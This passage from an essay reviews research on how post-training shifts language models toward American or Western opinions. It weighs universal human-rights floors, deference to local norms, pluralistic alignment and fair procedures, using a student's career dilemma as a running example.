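Comparing a model before and after post-training comes closer to isolating the cause. Post-training usually consists mainly of supervised fine-tuning on example answers and preference training on comparisons between answers.

In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) measured how much more closely models' answers to 245 questions from GlobalOpinionQA matched those of Americans than those of people in other countries. The table shows this gap in percentage points for Llama 2 and its chat version. A negative number means the model's answers were closer to those of people in the other country.

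| Compared with | Llama 2 before post-training | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

Almost all of the gap for Jordan and a little over half of the gap for China appeared during post-training. The gaps for Germany and Australia did not change significantly. An earlier study of American opinion, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), found a similar shift in models trained on human feedback, towards the views of more liberal, educated and wealthy Americans.

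Fernandez de Landa and colleagues separated the two stages, using English questions and the openly published OLMo models. They measured how evenly each model spread its answers across countries. A score of 1 means the model mentioned all countries equally often, and a score near 0 means it nearly always mentioned the same one.

| Model | Before post-training | After supervised fine-tuning | Finished model |
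|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| OLMo-2 32B | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Olmo-3 7B | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Olmo-3 7B Think | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

Most of the concentration of answers on a few countries, chiefly the United States and Japan, appeared during supervised fine-tuning. The researchers say that later training only marginally reversed this, but for OLMo-2 32B it reversed half. They also compared eight other models before and after post-training as a whole. Answers became more concentrated in seven and slightly less concentrated in Gemma 2 9B.

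A change that appears during post-training may still come from the text a model was first trained on. A model that has only learned to continue text is often bad at answering questions, and its scattered answers can be mistaken for balanced ones. For example, Ryan and colleagues tested whether models could guess a secret word from a conversation between American, Indian or Nigerian speakers of English. Before post-training, Mistral guessed correctly only about 8% of the time for all three groups, which left little room for a gap. One version of supervised fine-tuning raised its accuracy by 29 points for Americans and 15 for Indians. The fine-tuning examples may have favoured American English, or they may have taught the model to use what it had already learned about American English.

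### Human feedback, example answers and web text

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) offer good evidence that example answers can create a difference between models as well as expose an existing one. They trained the same models separately on WildChat, a set of users' conversations with ChatGPT, and Alpaca, a set of AI-written instructions and answers. They then tracked whether the models' answers to political questions supported a position, opposed it or stayed neutral. A small Llama model's neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points with WildChat but by only 1 point with Alpaca, which instead raised supportive answers by 15 points. Both versions started from the same model, so the contrast can't be due to the text it first learned from.

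Preference training on standard datasets usually had less effect, but one method still raised support for climate action by 27 points, so Bhatia and colleagues overstate the result when they call it "minimal to no value drift". They argue that the changes were generally smaller because the chosen and rejected answers in these datasets mostly differ in style and express similar values. When they built pairs of answers that took opposite sides, DPO changed the models' positions much more. This fits the earlier point that raters can't teach a preference if the answers they compare never differ in that respect.

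Preference data can have a large effect when opinions differ. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on mixtures of the majority answers of opposing American groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, in different proportions. On questions that the training data covered, every combination of training methods tested produced a model more one-sided than its data. The effect was smaller on other questions. Because the groups were all American, the size of any effect between countries remains unknown.

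Pretraining text seems to matter most for subjects that post-training rarely covers. Ryan and colleagues asked language models and a reward model, Starling, to judge countries on 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag. Starling's ranking closely matched Americans' opinions of other countries (a correlation of 0.93 with a 2017 poll). But the assistant trained with Starling did not adopt this ranking, and its answers stayed close to those of other models built on Mistral, including Mistral before any post-training. A biased reward model therefore does not always produce an assistant with the same bias.

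No study yet supports assigning each cause a percentage of the lean towards American opinion. The comparisons suggest that post-training causes much of the measurable lean, but they do not show that human raters cause it. Of the four chat models that Ryan and colleagues tested, only Llama 2 Chat learned from human preferences. The other three learned from GPT-4's preferences and shifted in a similar way. Llama 2 Chat's developers did not release the version trained only on example answers, so even for that model the effect of the raters can't be separated from that of the examples.

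Human preferences may still have played an indirect part. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on human feedback, and other developers then used its judgements and answers to train their own models. A rater's choice could therefore influence an assistant whose developer never hired a rater.

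## When one population's norms may be applied to everyone

Suppose a reward model has learned American manners, and users in Indonesia would have ranked the same answers differently. To judge whether the developer has wronged anyone, we need a view about whose norms a developer may apply to people who don't share them. The difference in rankings alone doesn't settle the question either way, because one side of a disagreement can be mistaken. Societies used to disagree about slavery, and few people now think that the disagreement counted in favour of slavery.

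### The argument from disagreement

The philosopher John Mackie argued in 1977 that moral diversity is evidence against objective moral facts, meaning facts about right and wrong that don't depend on what anyone thinks. He admitted that diversity alone proves nothing, since scientists disagree too. But he thought scientists disagree because their evidence is inadequate, whereas moral codes differ because people live differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory* gives his example of monogamy, which some societies practise and others don't. It seems more likely that each society came to approve of what its members were already doing than that one perceived a moral truth about marriage that the other missed.

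The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) describes how people who seem to disagree about morality may share the same principles. If one society accepts polygamy and another rejects it, each may be applying a shared principle to its own conditions. Other disagreements are about facts, as when two people differ over the death penalty because only one of them believes it deters murder. Similarly, a rater who dislikes the advice to confront a boss may have the same values as one who likes it, but live where workers lose their jobs for doing so.

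Another reply is probably more damaging to Mackie. People may approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, but that isn't evidence about whether monogamy is right. His explanation works equally well whether or not there are moral facts, so at most it removes one reason for believing in them.

The harder cases are disagreements that would remain even if everyone were well informed and reasoned carefully. The philosophers John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich suggest one example, the "culture of honour" among white people in the American South, which permits harsh responses to minor insults. Psychologists have traced it to settlers from herding societies, where a reputation for violence helped to protect a man's cattle. The ten-society study of accidents and intentions may offer another example. But Doris and colleagues call their suggestion tentative, and nobody has shown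 that either difference would survive long reflection.

Even if Mackie is right that there are no objective moral facts, that wouldn't support tolerance, because "nobody should impose their norms on others" wouldn't be an objective moral fact either.

Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* that developers can largely set this debate aside. In practice, they can only align an AI system with people's beliefs about value, whether or not those beliefs match any moral facts. Even someone who had found the true moral theory couldn't convince everyone else, so building it into a powerful technology would mean imposing it on people who didn't accept it. Gabriel therefore looks for principles that people with different beliefs could all regard as fair.

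The main proposals are easier to compare on a single case. A student writes to an assistant: "My parents have decided that I should become a doctor. I would rather teach music. Should I do what they say?"

### A universal floor

One proposal is to apply a few norms everywhere, usually human rights, and leave the rest open. Gabriel cites theorists such as Jack Donnelly and Joshua Cohen, who argue that people can support the same rights for different reasons. One person may believe that human life is sacred, another may see rights as a contract between citizen and state, and a third may value them because they prevent a lot of suffering. The philosopher John Rawls called such agreement an overlapping consensus. Writers have found justifications for human rights in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. Evidence that societies praise the same kinds of cooperation also makes some common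 ground more plausible.

Gabriel also describes a trade-off. Most people accept rights against being harmed, but these rights rule out little of what an assistant might say. Rights to goods such as health care would give developers more guidance but have less support around the world. Human rights also mainly govern how states treat individuals, so it isn't obvious what they require of a chatbot.

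Article 23 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes the right to free choice of employment, so an assistant that respects it shouldn't tell the student that the parents' decision is binding. But a student who decides to obey has also made a free choice, so the article doesn't settle what the student should do. A minimum standard like this doesn't cover most of what raters judge, including whether an answer is too blunt.

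Current models don't consistently apply even this minimum standard of human rights. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right, and translated them into seven other languages. Eleven models responded, and GPT-4.1 scored their responses from 1 (strongly rejects the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorses it). Most models were more favourable to restrictions in Chinese and Hindi than in English. The most extreme case was GPT-3.5, an older model, which averaged 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. Models also accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights, such as the choice of work, more readily than limits on civil and political rights.

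Some restrictions are reasonable, so a high score isn't always a failure. The variation between languages is harder to defend, because the scenarios were the same in every language. Machine translation may explain some of it, and the scores are rough. Two people who scored a sample of the responses gave the same score only 56% of the time.

### Deference to local norms

Another proposal is that an assistant should follow the norms of the society where it is used. Many people associate this proposal with moral relativism, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2015) names Gilbert Harman, Jesse Prinz, David Velleman and David Wong as defenders of forms of that view. But relativism is a view about what makes moral claims true, and a relativist whose own society believes in spreading its norms has no obvious reason to follow another society's norms instead.

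The political arguments for deferring to local norms are better. *Culture in the Code* (2026) objects that alignment with "human" values often means alignment with Western ones. If an assistant instead follows principles that a society has endorsed, its users there live under rules they have accepted, and Gabriel agrees that this largely avoids domination. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that nations should be free to choose their own approach to AI, though not unconditionally. It bases this freedom on human rights, so its case for local choice depends on a universal standard.

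Gabriel gives three reasons why deference to local norms has limits. Some local practices are oppressive, and majority support doesn't make them acceptable. Decent societies with different norms still come into conflict, so they need some common standards. And AI may be hard to divide up by country, as the internet has been.

Deferring to local norms also requires deciding whose norms count as local. The national majority may expect children to obey their parents, while the student's friends, religious community or city do not. The student presumably knows what the parents' generation expects and is asking because that hasn't settled the matter. An assistant can still use local knowledge to explain how refusing might affect the student's finances or family relationships, without treating the custom as the answer.

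### Whether less Western models violate more rights

Deferring to each population's norms could conflict with applying a minimum standard to everyone. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, tested this by giving five models questions from the World Values Survey. They ranked countries by how closely people's answers matched each model's, and compared this with rankings of how Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) the countries are. Of the five models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were generally the closest to WEIRD countries, and BLOOM, trained on 46 human languages, was the least close.

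Three of the models (GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM) then judged whether each answer violated any article of the Universal Declaration or of three regional charters. An answer counted as a violation if at least two of the three models judged it to be one. The table lists the models roughly from most to least WEIRD and shows the share of each model's answers that counted as violations.

| Model | Universal Declaration | Southeast Asian charter | Arab charter | African charter |
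|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 13.9% | 16.7% | 13.0% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4 | 11.9% | 13.5% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| Llama-3 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 16.4% | 16.2% |
| Qwen | 14.0% | 13.7% | 15.4% | 15.6% |
| BLOOM | 15.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 15.2% |

Zhou and colleagues report that the less WEIRD models were 2% to 4% more likely to violate human rights, but this is true only in comparison with GPT-4. GPT-3.5 did about as badly as Qwen on the Universal Declaration, and both GPT-3.5 and Llama-3 did worse than BLOOM on all three regional charters. GPT-4 gave fewer objectionable answers than the other models, which could have more to do with how OpenAI trained it than with how Western it is.

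The differences are also small. The paper lists 279 survey questions, and if each percentage is a share of these, the gap between GPT-4 and BLOOM on the Universal Declaration is about ten answers. The researchers checked 150 judgements by hand and found 91% correct, but a judge that never reported a violation would have been right about 86% of the time if violations were as rare in that sample as in the main results. Some answers counted as violations also described an abuse without approving of it, such as GPT-4 and BLOOM's answer that opposition candidates are "fairly often" prevented from running.

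The conflict is clearer in the survey data than in the model scores. In New Zealand, 91% of respondents said a man is never justified in beating his wife, compared with 23% in Tajikistan, where most chose an answer between "never" and "always". A habit of avoiding the ends of a scale might explain part of this gap. Even so, an assistant that followed majority opinion in Tajikistan could not treat wife-beating as always wrong, and it would disregard the 23% who think it is.

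### Three kinds of pluralism

Instead of choosing one standard, developers could build an assistant that represents several. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways of doing this:

- An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable.
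- A steerable model can answer faithfully from a chosen perspective, such as a culture, a philosophy or a particular value.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

They recommend the first for giving advice, and it suits the student well. The assistant could explain the cases for obeying and for refusing, as well as compromises such as teaching music part-time while studying medicine. If the student asked, a steerable assistant could answer as someone who takes duty to parents very seriously.

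Under distributional pluralism, if 60% of people in the student's country thought that children should obey, the assistant would tell 60% of such students to become doctors and the other 40% to refuse, regardless of their circumstances. Matching a population's opinions avoids ordinary training's tendency to exaggerate majorities, but it is a poor way to advise one person. Sorensen and colleagues mainly recommend it for simulating a population, for example to try out a survey.

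Pluralism also doesn't remove the need to choose a standard, because someone has to decide which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues' definition allows an answer to qualify if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. This test alone would admit answers about wife-beating that almost any human-rights standard excludes. Sorensen and colleagues therefore allow developers to add top-down restrictions, for example for safety, which brings back a version of the universal floor.

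### Fair procedures and the norms of a role

People who can't agree on an answer may still agree on a fair way to choose the rules. The first of three ways Gabriel considers is to look for principles that already have an overlapping consensus, such as human rights. A review of 84 AI ethics documents found widespread support for values such as transparency and fairness, which seems to show such a consensus. But the documents came disproportionately from companies and rich countries, and people who support "fairness" can mean quite different things by it.

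The second is Rawls's veil of ignorance. People imagine choosing rules without knowing their own beliefs or their place in society, so nobody can tailor the rules to themselves. Gabriel thinks they would probably want AI to be safe and, more tentatively, under human control. People who didn't know whether they would be the student or a parent, or which country they would live in, would be unlikely to want an assistant that always took one side. They might well accept one that described the options honestly and left the decision to the family members involved.

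The third proposal is to vote on the rules. A vote can give rules a legitimacy that a philosopher's reasoning can't, because people have endorsed them. It also raises questions such as whether the voters should be individuals or states. Social choice theorists have proved that no method of combining individual rankings satisfies every mild condition of reasonableness. Gabriel warns that under any of these proposals, it would be a mistake to tie AI too closely to current opinion, because people in the past accepted serious injustices and people today may be doing the same.

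In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences are the wrong target for alignment, because people form them from deeper values and reasons, and because they change with time and context. When raters compare two answers, they mostly judge whether an answer is good of its kind, by criteria such as helpfulness, rather than report what they would want for themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would make those criteria the explicit target and have everyone affected negotiate them separately for each role that AI plays. Under their proposal, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant.

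If most raters don't notice that a phrase insults a minority, pooling their judgements teaches the model that the phrase is harmless. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the judgements of the people most affected, partly because they tend to know more about the harm. If groups can't negotiate an agreement, they suggest using the rules that people would probably have agreed on, or letting groups run separate systems where these do little harm to outsiders.

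On their account, a good assistant recognises that some choices are hard. It helps the student make an informed decision without pretending to know whether medicine or music is better for them. It would do the same for a parent who asked how to talk to the student, but it wouldn't help the parent deceive the student.

One objection is that this ideal isn't neutral either. Leaving the decision to the student favors individual choice, and in some families a good adviser would send the student back to the parents. *Positive Alignment* (2026) points out that both autonomy and family obligation mean different things in different societies. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that society must decide collectively what makes a good assistant. They expect people to agree on such standards more easily than on a ranking of outcomes. This is plausible, but their paper doesn't test it. Researchers could do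 so by showing the same replies to parents and students in several countries and asking which ones an assistant ought to give.

### The objection from stereotyping

Any method that adapts answers to a user's country risks treating the person as a typical member of it. An assistant might stress duty to a student in Mumbai who wants to teach music, repeating the parents' argument, and stress independence to a student in London who cares deeply about family obligations. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad categories can hide differences between people's views in this way. Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez (2025), in *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment*, likewise object to loading a culture's survey answers into a model, and suggest finding out which values matter to people when they use a particular system.

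In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) generated about 319,000 short scenarios in which someone's wishes conflict with a local custom. For example, guests at a dinner in India are expected to wait for the host, but one guest wants to eat while the food is hot. Six models chose whether the person should follow the custom or their own preference.

Llama and GPT-5.4 mini allowed the preference most often, while Mistral almost always chose the custom, even when the host also preferred to ignore it. On average, models favored personal preferences more in Western and Latin American settings than in Asian and Middle Eastern ones. This looks like stereotyping, but it could also reflect the customs themselves, which differed by country, and a rule about religious dress may matter more than one about tipping. Models were also stricter with locals than with visitors from distant countries,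 which many hosts would consider reasonable.

The researchers asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States about 63 scenarios. Participants said what they would do themselves and what would be socially appropriate. In Brazil and India, people allowed more room for personal preference in their own choices than they thought society would. In the United States and South Africa, they allowed slightly less.

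People agreed least about scenarios set in their own country. Outsiders may share a simple picture of a place that residents know to be more varied, so strong agreement about what "people there" want can be a warning sign when most of the raters live elsewhere. The evidence is thin, since the 4,098 judgements amount to only six or seven answers per scenario from each country to each question. Everything was in English, and participants had to choose either the custom or the preference and could not choose a compromise.

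Models were poor at identifying which scenarios divided people. The highest correlation between their uncertainty and people's was 0.24. Giving a model a participant's country, age and gender didn't consistently bring its answers closer to those of similar people. This fits the earlier finding that simulated East Asian participants varied less than real ones.

Despite these results, developers still have reason to consider culture, because an assistant that makes no adjustments has a default that suits some populations better than others. In an invented example, 70% of students in a country want advice that gives great weight to family duty, and 30% want advice that starts from their own wishes. An assistant with a foreign default that always starts from the student's wishes would disappoint 70%. Following the national majority would disappoint only 30%, but those students would get the wrong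 kind of advice every time. If the assistant asked students what mattered to them and understood nine out of ten correctly, it would disappoint 10%.

Cultural tailoring and personalisation can conflict, even though *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classifies both as forms of steerable pluralism. For a choice that mainly affects the user, what the user says should usually count for more than a guess based on nationality. National patterns are more useful as a starting point when the user has said nothing relevant, and as information about how others are likely to react.

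Asking the user is not enough when someone else could be harmed. If a husband asks whether he may hit his wife, his own wishes and his compatriots' opinions are both poor guides, because his wife has the most at stake and isn't part of the conversation. On Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' account, a good assistant may refuse to help a user harm others. Minimum human rights standards would also protect her, however many people in the country agree with him.
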